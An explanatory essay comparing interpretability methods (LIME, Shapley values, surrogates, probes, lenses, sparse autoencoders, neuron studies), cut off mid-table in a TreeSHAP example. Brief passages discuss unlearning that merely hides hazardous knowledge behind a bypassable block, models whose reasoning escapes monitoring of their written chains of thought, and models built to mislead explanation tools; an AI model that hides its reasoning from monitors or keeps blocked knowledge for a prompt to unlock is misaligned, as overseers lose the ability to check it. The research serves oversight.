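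If a model labels an image "retro" because the whole picture is sepia, no list of patches from LIME will capture the reason. LIME's linear formula will also be a poor copy of the model if the model's behaviour is far from linear even close to x. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula fits the samples and showing the user the result, which seems like the minimum a user should ask for.

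### Shapley values: dividing the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the input features as players and the model's output as the payoff. Imagine that the features start out unknown and we reveal them one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in output when we reveal it. As the change may depend on which features came earlier, we average over every possible order:

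φ_i = Σ [ |S|!·(|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain feature i. The value f(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

This is easy to work out for network A when both inputs are on. We need a baseline to stand for "unknown", and (0,0) is a natural choice. There are only two orders:

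| Order of switching on | Output at each stage | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 0, 1, 0 | +1 | −1 |
| x2, then x1 | 0, 1, 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 |

Both Shapley values are 0, but a user who reads zero as "irrelevant" will be mistaken, because switching off either input changes the output. The calculation is correct. The values must add up to the difference between the output at (1,1) and the output at the baseline. That difference is 0 and the two inputs play identical roles, so the only fair division is zero for each.

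The main argument for Shapley values is that they are the only scores of this additive kind with three properties. The scores and the baseline output add up to the model's output, an absent feature gets a score of zero, and a feature's score doesn't fall if we change the model so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Scores from LIME don't generally have all three properties.

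Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide the credit in simple cases. In one, a sickness score is 5 with a fever or a cough alone, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. With both symptoms, the formula gives each one ½·(5 − 0) + ½·(2 − 5) = 1. People's answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with LIME or DeepLIFT, another method. This is decent evidence that Shapley values match people's sense of fair credit. That match doesn't help with network A, which has almost the same structure, because a fair division there still hides the fact that the inputs matter.

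Nobody computes the full formula for a large model. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and thirty have more than a billion. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Most models also can't run with some of their inputs missing, so the usual solution is to fill the gaps with values from other rows of the dataset and average the outputs.

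One way to estimate the values is to sample orders at random. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP is more economical. Like LIME, it switches random combinations of features on and off, runs the model, and fits a straight-line formula, but it weights each combination by

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s)·s·(M − s) ]

where M is the number of features, s is the number switched on, and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from M. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with no penalty for complexity, the fitted formula gives the Shapley values. With ten features, a combination with one feature on has a weight of 0.1, while a combination with five on has about 0.0014. Combinations that are nearly empty or nearly full therefore count most. The weight is infinite when all or none of the features are on, which forces the formula to be exactly right at those two points. KernelSHAP can be used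 with any model; faster versions, such as TreeSHAP for decision trees, use the structure of one type.

### Copying the whole model

LIME and Shapley values explain one prediction at a time. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) calls this local interpretability. Global interpretability means that people can follow the model's logic for every possible outcome. To aim for that, someone can train a surrogate, which is a readable model that learns from the complex model's answers instead of the true ones. The survey distinguishes a surrogate's accuracy, which is how often it is right, from its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the model it copies, so a surrogate of a bad model should make the same mistakes.

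Ming, Qu and Bertini (2018), in *RuleMatrix*, turn a classifier into a list of if-then rules in four steps:

1. Estimate how the training data are distributed, including which values tend to occur together.
2. Draw new data points from this distribution.
3. Ask the classifier to label them.
4. Train a rule list on the labelled points.

The second step matters because the classifier can label any number of generated points, including points unlike any in the original data. The tool then displays the rules as a grid, with a row for each rule and a column for each feature.

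Ming and colleagues measured fidelity as the share of test points on which the rules and the classifier agreed. Averaged over ten runs, it was above 90% on most of their seven datasets. On data about a bank's marketing campaign, it fell from 96.4% for a network with one hidden layer to 89.1% for a network with four, where the rules disagreed with the network on about one customer in nine. More samples generally improve fidelity but make the list much longer, so Ming and colleagues suggest adding samples until fidelity is good or the list passes a limit such as 60 rules. The display also shows each rule's fidelity, so users can see which rules match the classifier poorly.

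The form of the surrogate can matter more than the number of samples. Suppose we copy network A with a linear formula, a + b1·x1 + b2·x2, and choose a, b1 and b2 to minimize the squared error over all four possible inputs. The average output is 0.5 whether x1 is on or off, so the best value for b1 is 0. The same holds for x2, so b2 is also 0. The best formula is therefore the overall average, 0.5, which ignores both inputs and is wrong by 0.5 every time.

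The rule list "If both are on, return 0; otherwise, if both are off, return 0; otherwise, return 1" agrees with the network on all four answers. The straight line fails because of its form, so knowing the network's weights would not improve it. A user who checks a surrogate's fidelity will discover this kind of failure, but one who looks only at its coefficients may conclude that the model ignores its inputs.

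For images, the hard part is generating useful examples. *DeepVID* (Wang, Gou and colleagues, 2019) uses a second network to create images between a 4 and a 9. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, this network compresses an image of each digit into ten numbers, then turns values between the two sets back into images. The surrogate only has to tell 4s from 9s among images like these, so it can be far simpler than a copy of the whole classifier.

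Surrogates are still used for image models. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) includes ELUDE, which fits a linear model to a black-box classifier's predictions, using labels for concepts in the image as inputs.

### Unstable samples

Methods that rely on random samples can explain the same prediction differently on different runs. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found sources of uncertainty in LIME that users should not overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues had described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives distant samples little weight. This weighting only partly solves the problem, because if most samples are distant, the explanation depends on the few close ones, which may change from run to run.

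A better reply is that users can measure the noise. Lundberg and Lee repeated their estimates 200 times at each sample size and plotted the spread. KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model than simple sampling to reach a similar accuracy. Anyone can repeat an explanation several times and discard rankings that keep changing. This requires more runs of the model, which may be a serious problem if each run is slow or expensive.

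### Inputs that could never occur

These methods also run models on unrealistic inputs. To simplify the calculation, tools that estimate Shapley values commonly assume that features are independent, so they may give a 21-year-old the number of pregnancies of a much older woman. We may learn little about the model's outputs for real patients from its output for such a row. Someone can also deliberately build a model that misleads these tools.

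DECE illustrates both the problem and a remedy. In one scenario, a medical student hypothesizes that a diabetes model predicts good health for everyone under 40 with low glucose. All 167 such patients in the data fit the hypothesis, but the tool generates counterexamples, many of them with a high body mass index. The student narrows the group until the only remaining counterexamples have a blood pressure of 0. When the student then requires a blood pressure of at least 40, the tool finds no more counterexamples, and 86 real patients remain in the group.

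*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) rightly presents DECE's ability to go beyond the available data as an advantage, since nothing in the real patients' data had suggested that the first hypothesis was wrong. The drawback is that someone has to recognise and exclude the impossible cases. Even those can be informative, because the zeros probably come from missing entries in the original records, and a model in use might well receive one.

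Tools can also avoid strange inputs by design. The What-If Tool's nearest counterfactual is always a real data point, though it may not be very near the original. DeepVID generates images that look like digits, but how realistic they are depends on how well the second network has learned to generate them.

### Methods that disagree

Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's scores can differ significantly from Shapley values for the same prediction. This worries users who want to know which features mattered and get two answers. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) suggests why this happens. It treats KernelSHAP as one case of a general procedure in which we choose a family of simple models, a way to alter the input, and a measure of error, and then find the model that fits best. If two methods make different choices, there's no reason to expect the same scores.

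Network A is small enough to show this without any sampling. These are all scores for the same prediction, with both inputs on:

| Method | Score for x1 | Score for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, baseline (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values, unknown inputs averaged over on and off | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| LIME-style line, all four inputs weighted equally | 0 | 0 |
| LIME-style line, weight halves for each input switched off | −0.33 | −0.33 |
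| LIME-style line, very small neighbourhood | close to −1 | close to −1 |

All of these numbers are correct. The last row describes behavior right next to (1,1), where switching an input back on lowers the output by 1. The first row divides up the difference in output from (0,0), which is zero. A counterfactual search would show that switching off either input alone changes the answer, which is probably the most useful thing to know about this network.

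So methods can disagree even when none of them has failed, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing its settings. Users should at least know the baseline for Shapley values and the neighbourhood size for LIME. In this case the settings change the result as much as the choice of method does. Researchers have also proved more general limits on what such scores can reveal.

### Counterfactuals for language models

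Language models make some of these problems worse. Removing words at random, as LIME does, often leaves text that no person would write, and testing each word of a long prompt individually takes many runs. *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, IEEE VIS 2025) presents LLM Analyzer, a system that tries to address both problems.

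Users of LLM Analyzer choose how large the pieces of text should be. The system then removes or replaces pieces in ways that keep the text fluent and meaningful. It uses the resulting counterfactuals to score each piece, and shows the scores in a table with the altered texts, so users can see the examples behind each score. If the first division of the text is unhelpful, they can try another. Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues argue that people should take part in the process of explanation, whereas earlier methods often gave them a single result to accept.

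They tested the system in a study with people who work with language models and in interviews with experts, and report that it was usable and effective. But replacing phrases to keep the text fluent makes the scores harder to interpret. If the system deletes a phrase, any change in the model's answer must come from the deletion, but if it replaces the phrase, the change may come from the new words, so users need to read the altered texts before they trust the scores.

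## The case for tools that read a model's internals

Every method in the previous section records a model's inputs and outputs, which show what the model did on the inputs that someone tried. People who favour reading internals also want to know how the model produced its outputs and what information it holds but never reveals in them.

Network A shows both on a small scale. It returns 0 whether both inputs are off or both are on, so the output alone can't be used to tell these cases apart. The hidden values are 0 and 0 in the first case and 2 and 1 in the second, so the network does distinguish them internally. It also computes the number of inputs that are on, which it stores in h1 but doesn't return. Nobody could infer either fact from the four outputs, because other networks with different hidden values give the same outputs.

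testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, quotes the most ambitious version of the argument, which Elhage and colleagues gave in 2021. They wanted to work out a language model's detailed computations, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. This could help explain known safety problems, and perhaps predict problems in models that nobody has built yet. Someone who only tests outputs has to hit on the right input first.

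A more concrete case is "unlearning", extra training meant to make a model forget hazardous facts. If the model then fails a test on hacking, its answers look the same whether the facts are gone or merely blocked. Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked inside public models after cybersecurity unlearning and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). A tester might eventually find a prompt that gets past the block, but failing to find one wouldn't show that the facts are gone.

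Recent trends also support reading models' internals. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people monitor them by reading it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, worries that this will work less well as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey works on interpretability at Anthropic and so has a stake in the argument, but the findings are more credible because two companies reported them about their own models and they are unwelcome.

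### Averages and matches

The most direct approach is to record activations and display a summary of them.

ActiVis, the tool from Facebook whose grid has a row for each group of inputs, does this by averaging. The user defines groups of inputs, such as all questions with a certain label or all those containing a certain word. The tool runs the network on every input in a group G and computes, for each unit j,

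mean activation = (1/|G|) · Σ a_j(x)

where the sum runs over the inputs x in the group and a_j(x) is the unit's activation for x. The user can sort the units by their averages for one group and check whether the units at the top respond to other groups too. Single inputs can also have rows, so a developer can compare one misclassified question with the average for its class.

These single rows matter more than they might seem to. Here is the grid for network A:

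| Row | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average where the output is 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average where the output is 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both inputs off | 0 | 0 |
| Both inputs on | 2 | 1 |

h1 looks irrelevant to the output from the first two rows, because its average is 1 in both groups. The second group's average comes from a 0 and a 2, but the user sees this only after adding the individual inputs.

LSTMVis, the tool for recurrent networks, starts from a passage instead of a group. The user selects a phrase and sets a threshold, and the tool lists the units whose activations stay above the threshold throughout the phrase. The user can restrict the list to units that are below the threshold just before and just after the phrase. The tool then searches the dataset for other passages where the same units are above the threshold together. If the selected phrase and most of the matches are inside quotation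 marks, the units may be tracking quotations. The tool can also show labels such as parts of speech next to the matches, which makes a shared pattern easier to spot.

Both tools are good for coming up with hypotheses but weaker at testing them, because the matched passages probably have several things in common and the user may notice only one.

### Probes

A linear probe starts from a hypothesis. It is a small classifier that tries to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from a model's activations. A researcher would train one like this:

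1. Collect inputs and label each one as having the property or not.
2. Run the model on them and record the activations, a, at one layer.
3. Find weights w and a bias b for which p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + b))) is close to 1 for inputs that have the property and close to 0 for the rest.
4. Check the probe on labelled inputs that it did not train on.

Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful classifier might compute the property itself from other information in the activations. A weighted sum can succeed only if the layer already holds the property in a simple form.

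In network A, no linear probe can read the property "exactly one input is on" from the inputs, by the same proof that rules out a single unit for XOR. A linear probe can read it from the hidden layer, because h1 − 2·h2 is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. The hidden layer has therefore turned the inputs into a form from which a weighted sum can compute the property.

A failed probe can also show that information is missing. When only one input is on, h1 and h2 have the same values whichever input it is, so no probe can tell from them which one is on. In a large model, a failed linear probe is weaker evidence that the information is missing, because it may be present in a more complicated form.

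A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe found. Suppose we add a third hidden unit to network A, h3 = ReLU(x1), and set its output weight to 0. A probe can now read x1 perfectly from the hidden layer, but h3 has no effect on any answer.

### Reading a middle layer as words

Language models allow a shortcut that needs no labels. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which keep a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

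The logit lens applies this final step early. If h is the list after some middle layer, the lens computes

softmax(W_U · h)

after the same rescaling that the model applies at the end. The result is a ranking of tokens for each layer, so a user can watch the likely next word change as the text passes through the model. If someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the user would hope to see "Texas" in the middle layers and "Austin" later on.

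W_U fits the last layer, but earlier layers may hold the same information in a different form. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which allows for this difference. A Jacobian is a table of gradients. Here it records how much a small change in each number in the middle layer would change each number later in the model. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts to get one fixed translation per layer. The paper reports that the J-lens uncovers reasoning and reactions that don't appear in the model's output, so a tool that inspects only outputs would miss them.

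Averaging also causes trouble here because some positions contribute very noisy gradients, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates*. Their J++ lens sorts a layer's activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens did. They ask readers to treat this result as preliminary.

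In *the logit lens zoo*, mischief (2026) organises the many existing lenses into a family tree and loosely defines a lens as anything that turns activations into output that is somewhat interpretable and "maybe causally relevant". The "maybe" is fair because a lens, like a probe, shows only what someone can read out of a layer, not whether the model uses that information.

### Sparse autoencoders

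Researchers have to choose a property before they can train a probe to detect it, and a lens describes everything in single tokens. They developed sparse autoencoders hoping to list a model's concepts without naming them in advance.

Researchers usually call a network's hidden units neurons, and in a transformer the word normally refers to the hidden units of the MLPs, the feedforward networks inside each layer. Many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, from an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the usual explanation, which is that a model has more features to encode than dimensions, so it spreads each feature over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many features. Researchers call this superposition.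 If this explanation is right, reading one neuron at a time won't work.

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations x from one place in the model, rewrites them as a longer list z, and then tries to rebuild x from z. *ConceptViz* gives the two steps:

- encoding: z = f(W_enc·x + b_enc)
- decoding: x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Here f is usually ReLU or a variant of it, and x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. Each entry of z is one learned feature, and each column of W_dec is the pattern of activations that this feature stands for. Training makes the following loss small:

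loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|z_i|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the total size of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, a wide autoencoder could copy its input. Researchers also fix the columns of W_dec at length 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could shrink z without changing the reconstruction by making W_dec larger. Some versions drop the penalty and cap the number of non-zero features instead.

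Network A is small enough to solve by hand. An autoencoder with two learned features, P and Q, can rebuild its hidden layer perfectly:

- P = ReLU(h1 − 2·h2), which stands for the pattern (1, 0)
- Q = ReLU(2.24·h2), which stands for the pattern (0.89, 0.45)

| Inputs on | h1 | h2 | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.24 |

When both inputs are on, 2.24 times (0.89, 0.45) gives back (2, 1), apart from rounding. The autoencoder could also have copied h1 and h2 directly with no error, but the features would then add up to 3 in the last row instead of 2.24, so the loss is lower with P and Q.

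P is on when exactly one input is on, and Q is on when both are. These descriptions are tidier than "how many inputs are on", our best description of h1. But the network has no unit for P. The autoencoder built P from two units because the penalty is lower when fewer features are active at a time.

### Changing an activation

The methods described so far show what information someone can read from a layer. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers change the activation partway through a run and see how the output is affected.

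In network A with both inputs on, the hidden values are 2 and 1, and the output is 0. If we set h2 to 0 and let the calculation continue, the output becomes 2. With only x1 on, the hidden values are 1 and 0, so the same change leaves the output at 1. It also has no effect in the two remaining cases, so h2 affects the output only when both inputs are on. Setting h3, the extra unit from the discussion of probes, to 0 never changes the output, although a probe can read x1 from it.

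This is the standard answer to the objection that a readable signal may not affect the model's output. It's a good answer, but the results need careful interpretation. Setting h2 to 0 while h1 is 2 creates a combination of hidden values that no input produces, like running a model on an impossible patient. The choice of replacement also matters, as the choice of baseline does for Shapley values. Some researchers replace an activation with its average instead of 0. Replacing h2 with its average over the four inputs, 0.25, changes the output at (1,1) to 1.5 and lowers the output at (1,0), which setting h2 to 0 leaves unchanged, from 1 to 0.5.

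A unit can also matter even if switching it off changes little, because other units may do the same job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a language model gets a fact wrong. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so the fact has several routes through the model that people can still interpret.

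Researchers can add to an activation as well as remove it, which is called steering. To steer with a learned feature, they multiply its column of W_dec by a chosen strength and add the result to the layer's activations while the model generates text. A negative strength suppresses the feature.

### ConceptViz, from a word to a test

ConceptViz combines several of these methods in one visual tool. It was developed with Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model from Google with 26 layers. A public collection of sparse autoencoders covers every layer, and each autoencoder turns 2,304 activations into 16,384 learned features, which makes about 426,000 features across the model. Another language model wrote a short label for each feature after being shown the texts that activate it most.

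In one of the designers' examples, a user looks for features related to plants:

1. The user types "plant", and the tool suggests a more precise query about cultivation and agriculture.
2. The tool compares the query with the label of every feature and ranks the layers by how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 closest labels they contain. The user picks layer 4.
3. A map places features with similar labels close together. The user zooms in from a scientific region to an environmental one and finds a feature labelled as references to plants.
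4. The tool lists the tokens that the feature makes more likely, which include "plants" and "planted". It also plots sample texts by how strongly they activate the feature and how well they match its label.
5. The user tries new sentences, and then steers the model with the feature at different strengths.

The plot in the fourth step was the most useful part. It showed one text that activated the feature strongly but matched the label poorly. "Plant" meant a factory in that text, so the feature responds to the word itself as well as to vegetation. In the last step, the user asked the model to continue a sentence about walking into a beautiful garden. Turning the feature up filled the text with plants, while suppressing it moved the text towards the surroundings and the visitor's emotions.

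Twelve computer science students tested ConceptViz. All had done research involving language models and knew something about sparse autoencoders. After 20 minutes of training, they had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and 20 minutes to explore a subject of their own. They then rated ten statements from 1 to 5. The average ratings ranged from 4.33 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the workflow and for whether they would use the system again. The steering view averaged 4.58, although one student said that it sometimes took several attempts to learn anything from it.

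These ratings are good, but they don't show that the tool helps people find the right feature. The students didn't use another system for comparison, and the reported results include only ratings and comments, not how many students chose a suitable feature. People also tend to give generous ratings just after a friendly demonstration.

### Neurons or learned features

ConceptViz assumes that learned features are the right thing to look at. Researchers began to dispute this openly in 2026, with some arguing for a return to neurons.

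Network A illustrates the disagreement. A description in terms of P and Q is easier to read because each is on in only one kind of case, but one in terms of h1 and h2 follows what the network computes. Both are accurate, so the choice depends partly on whether someone wants a list of concepts or an explanation of the mechanism.

In 2023 the evidence clearly favoured learned features over neurons. Researchers at Anthropic graded the interpretability of both in a small one-layer language model, from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median learned feature scored 12. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that learned features still score as more interpretable on the standard tests. Transcoders, which imitate what an MLP does instead of rebuilding activations at one point, score higher still. But the paper's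 subtitle calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise", so learned features and neurons may differ less than the scores suggest.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay against the standard view. Cammarata argues that the field misread its own early evidence, some of which he had helped to produce. That evidence included a 2019 circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The model seemed to be storing the car in a hidden place for later neurons to read back, but Cammarata now says that nothing reads that combination. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, reports the new explanation for the neuron for cats and cars, which is that it responds to a V shape both have in common.

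Cammarata also retrained the image model behind these examples. In the original, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly legible. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, while the larger ones had several for particular kinds of car. A model that is short of neurons should mix unrelated things more under superposition, so the absence of extra mixing in the smaller versions is fairly strong evidence against superposition in that model.

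The essay's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. It counts "poles", the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, because the two signs may mean different things. Roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Much of what looks like a mixture of functions is one function that has spread to related inputs. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata admits that the percentages are only a rough guide and depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as one thing.

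*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had already distinguished the two ideas, describing several ways a neuron can respond to more than one thing without superposition. In Network A, h1 is one such neuron. It is active both when one input is on and when both are, even though the network has enough units. So Cammarata could be right about superposition while some neurons still have no single clear meaning.

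Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give firmer numbers in the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen sub-networks to zero, the model's loss, which measures its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that the model's predictions depend mostly on the strong activations, which are also the ones people can describe best.

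Two things make this less impressive than it sounds. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that the test left alone one sub-network that handles every token. If we include it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. (Ranking all the neurons together brings this down to 12%.) inneratom-ai also applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number:

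| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Nobody can read 286,000 neurons for each token, even if each one is clear. People will need a way to group them, and the groups might closely resemble learned features.

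Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds the token "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron mixes software with scripture if judged by its inputs, but its output is simple. In Part 1, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't confirm the 90% figure, which measures something else, but it weakens the original reason for giving up on neurons, which was mostly about what activates them.

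Another problem with learned features is that they leave out some of the information in a model's activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a language model performs when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations at a single layer. With the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually did no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq also objected that small changes in loss look harmless on the usual scale, especially for a good model. The same caution applies to the 2.9% from Tigges and colleagues.

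Other researchers doubt that the new work changes much. In the news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but not a significant update. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings. That number can only be a guess, but people can label most of a model's neurons and still not know how they work together. Cammarata also treats the importance of neuron combinations as an open question.

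Neurons now look much more readable than they did in 2023, and learned features look less necessary. Researchers have not shown that either can fully account for a large model, and some of the leading teams have stopped making this their main goal. Google DeepMind's team described its move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

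In Part 2, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do. Someone with good labels is probably better off training a probe, while someone without them can start with neurons straight away.

### Wrong labels

Whether people study neurons or features, they usually read the label rather than the activations, and the label can be wrong. The automated description of the "John" neuron doesn't mention John, because it summarises the texts that activate the neuron, which cover many different subjects. The label for the "plant" feature correctly described vegetation but omitted factories, which also activate the feature.

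Wrong labels are a bigger problem in a tool like ConceptViz, which searches by label. If a feature responds to poisons but its label describes chemistry, a search for "poison" may not return it. The plot of activation against label can expose a bad label only for a feature the user has already found.

Tigges and colleagues have made the most serious attempt to test labels. A second model, given only a neuron's description, could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since most random text has nothing to do with a given neuron. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off, which made the original model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values that the second model guessed from the description. This undid 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions are clearly informative, but they miss a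 fair amount.

Good average scores for a whole set of features are less reassuring. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, and the usual summary scores are often too similar to distinguish those features from the features of trained models. Anyone who plans to rely on a particular feature should test it, preferably on texts chosen to find cases where its label is wrong.

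Suppressing a feature tests its label better than steering does, because suppression removes something the model had computed. If we steer by adding a pattern that makes plant words more likely, the model will write about plants, whether or not it normally uses that pattern when it reads about gardens.

### New tools for each model

Most of the tools in this section depend on one model's weights, so they can't explain a new model as soon as it is available, as LIME can. Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 adds "John" in one version of Llama, but the neuron with the same number in another company's model will do something unrelated. Each new model requires new autoencoders, new labels for hundreds of thousands of features, and a new Jacobian for each layer. Probes are easier to transfer, since the labelled inputs can be reused and only the probe's weights need refitting.

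Some of this work is avoidable. ConceptViz's interface works on the labels, so it doesn't depend on the type of model, and its designers have also used it with autoencoders for GPT-series models. The logit lens needs no further training because it uses a matrix that every such model already has. Using individual neurons requires no further training either, although someone still has to describe them. Researchers can also feed text written by one model into a second model and analyse the second model's internals.

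The work needed to describe a new model's neurons also depends on how much the model differs from existing ones. Many models in use are fine-tuned versions of an existing model, trained a little further for a particular purpose. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses neurons' existing functions. If this holds generally, people could describe the neurons of a popular open model once and reuse most of the descriptions for the many models fine-tuned from it.

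## Whether the two groups are really separate

Wang and colleagues equated tools that use intermediate data with model-specific methods, and all other tools with model-agnostic ones. If they are right, a method that uses a model's internal data should work on only one type of model, and a method that doesn't use it should work on every type. Both claims have exceptions, but the exceptions to the second are clearer.

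Researchers already had separate words for the two properties. *Properties of Explanations*, a chapter from the older edition of the online textbook on interpretable machine learning, takes them from Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec (2018). Translucency is how much a method relies on looking inside the model, and portability is the range of models it works with. The chapter argues that less translucent methods are more portable because they treat the model as a black box. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, also defines the terms separately. But *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) treats them as two names for a method's dependence on access to the model's internals. If we define the terms that way, the two properties are identical by definition, and we can't test whether they are.

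If we keep them apart, we can ask of any method whether it needs the internals of the model it examines and, separately, whether it fits only one family of models.

| | Fits many families | Fits one family |
|---|---|---|
| Needs no internals | KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by switching input features on and off | User persona sampling, which has a chat model write the user's next message |
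| Needs internals | Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a baseline and the input | TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values from the splits of decision trees |

KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP are where the equation would put them. The other two are exceptions, although integrated gradients is a debatable one.

### TreeSHAP

Computing Shapley values requires the model's output when only some of the input features are known. KernelSHAP estimates this output by running the model on many altered rows. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents TreeSHAP as part of a tool called TreeExplainer. TreeSHAP instead walks down the tree. If a split tests a known feature, it follows the branch the input would take. If the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of training rows that went that way.

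This makes exact Shapley values practical, because the time needed no longer doubles with each extra feature. For a dataset of 3,939 kidney patients with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling would take almost two days of processor time to explain the predictions, and more than three years to score interactions between features as well. The exact method also has no sampling noise, so users don't have to check whether the scores have converged.

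A small example shows a drawback of the averaging step. Suppose a training set has ten rows with two inputs, x1 and x2. Both inputs are off in four rows and on in four others, only x1 is on in one row, and only x2 is on in one row. Two decision trees each return 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, so they give the same answers as network A. The trees differ only in which input they test first.

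Now take the input with both on, and the tree that asks about x1 first:

- If neither input is known, the average output is 0.2, because two of the ten rows have exactly one input on.
- If only x1 is known, the average is also 0.2, because one of the five rows with x1 on has x2 off.
- If only x2 is known, the average is 0.5, because the tree sends half of the rows down the branch where x1 is off.
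- If both are known, the output is 0.

The score for x1 is therefore ½·(0.2 − 0.2) + ½·(0 − 0.5) = −0.25, and the score for x2 is ½·(0.5 − 0.2) + ½·(0 − 0.2) = 0.05. The other tree swaps them:

| How the unknown inputs are handled | Score for x1 | Score for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP's default, tree that asks about x1 first | −0.25 | 0.05 |
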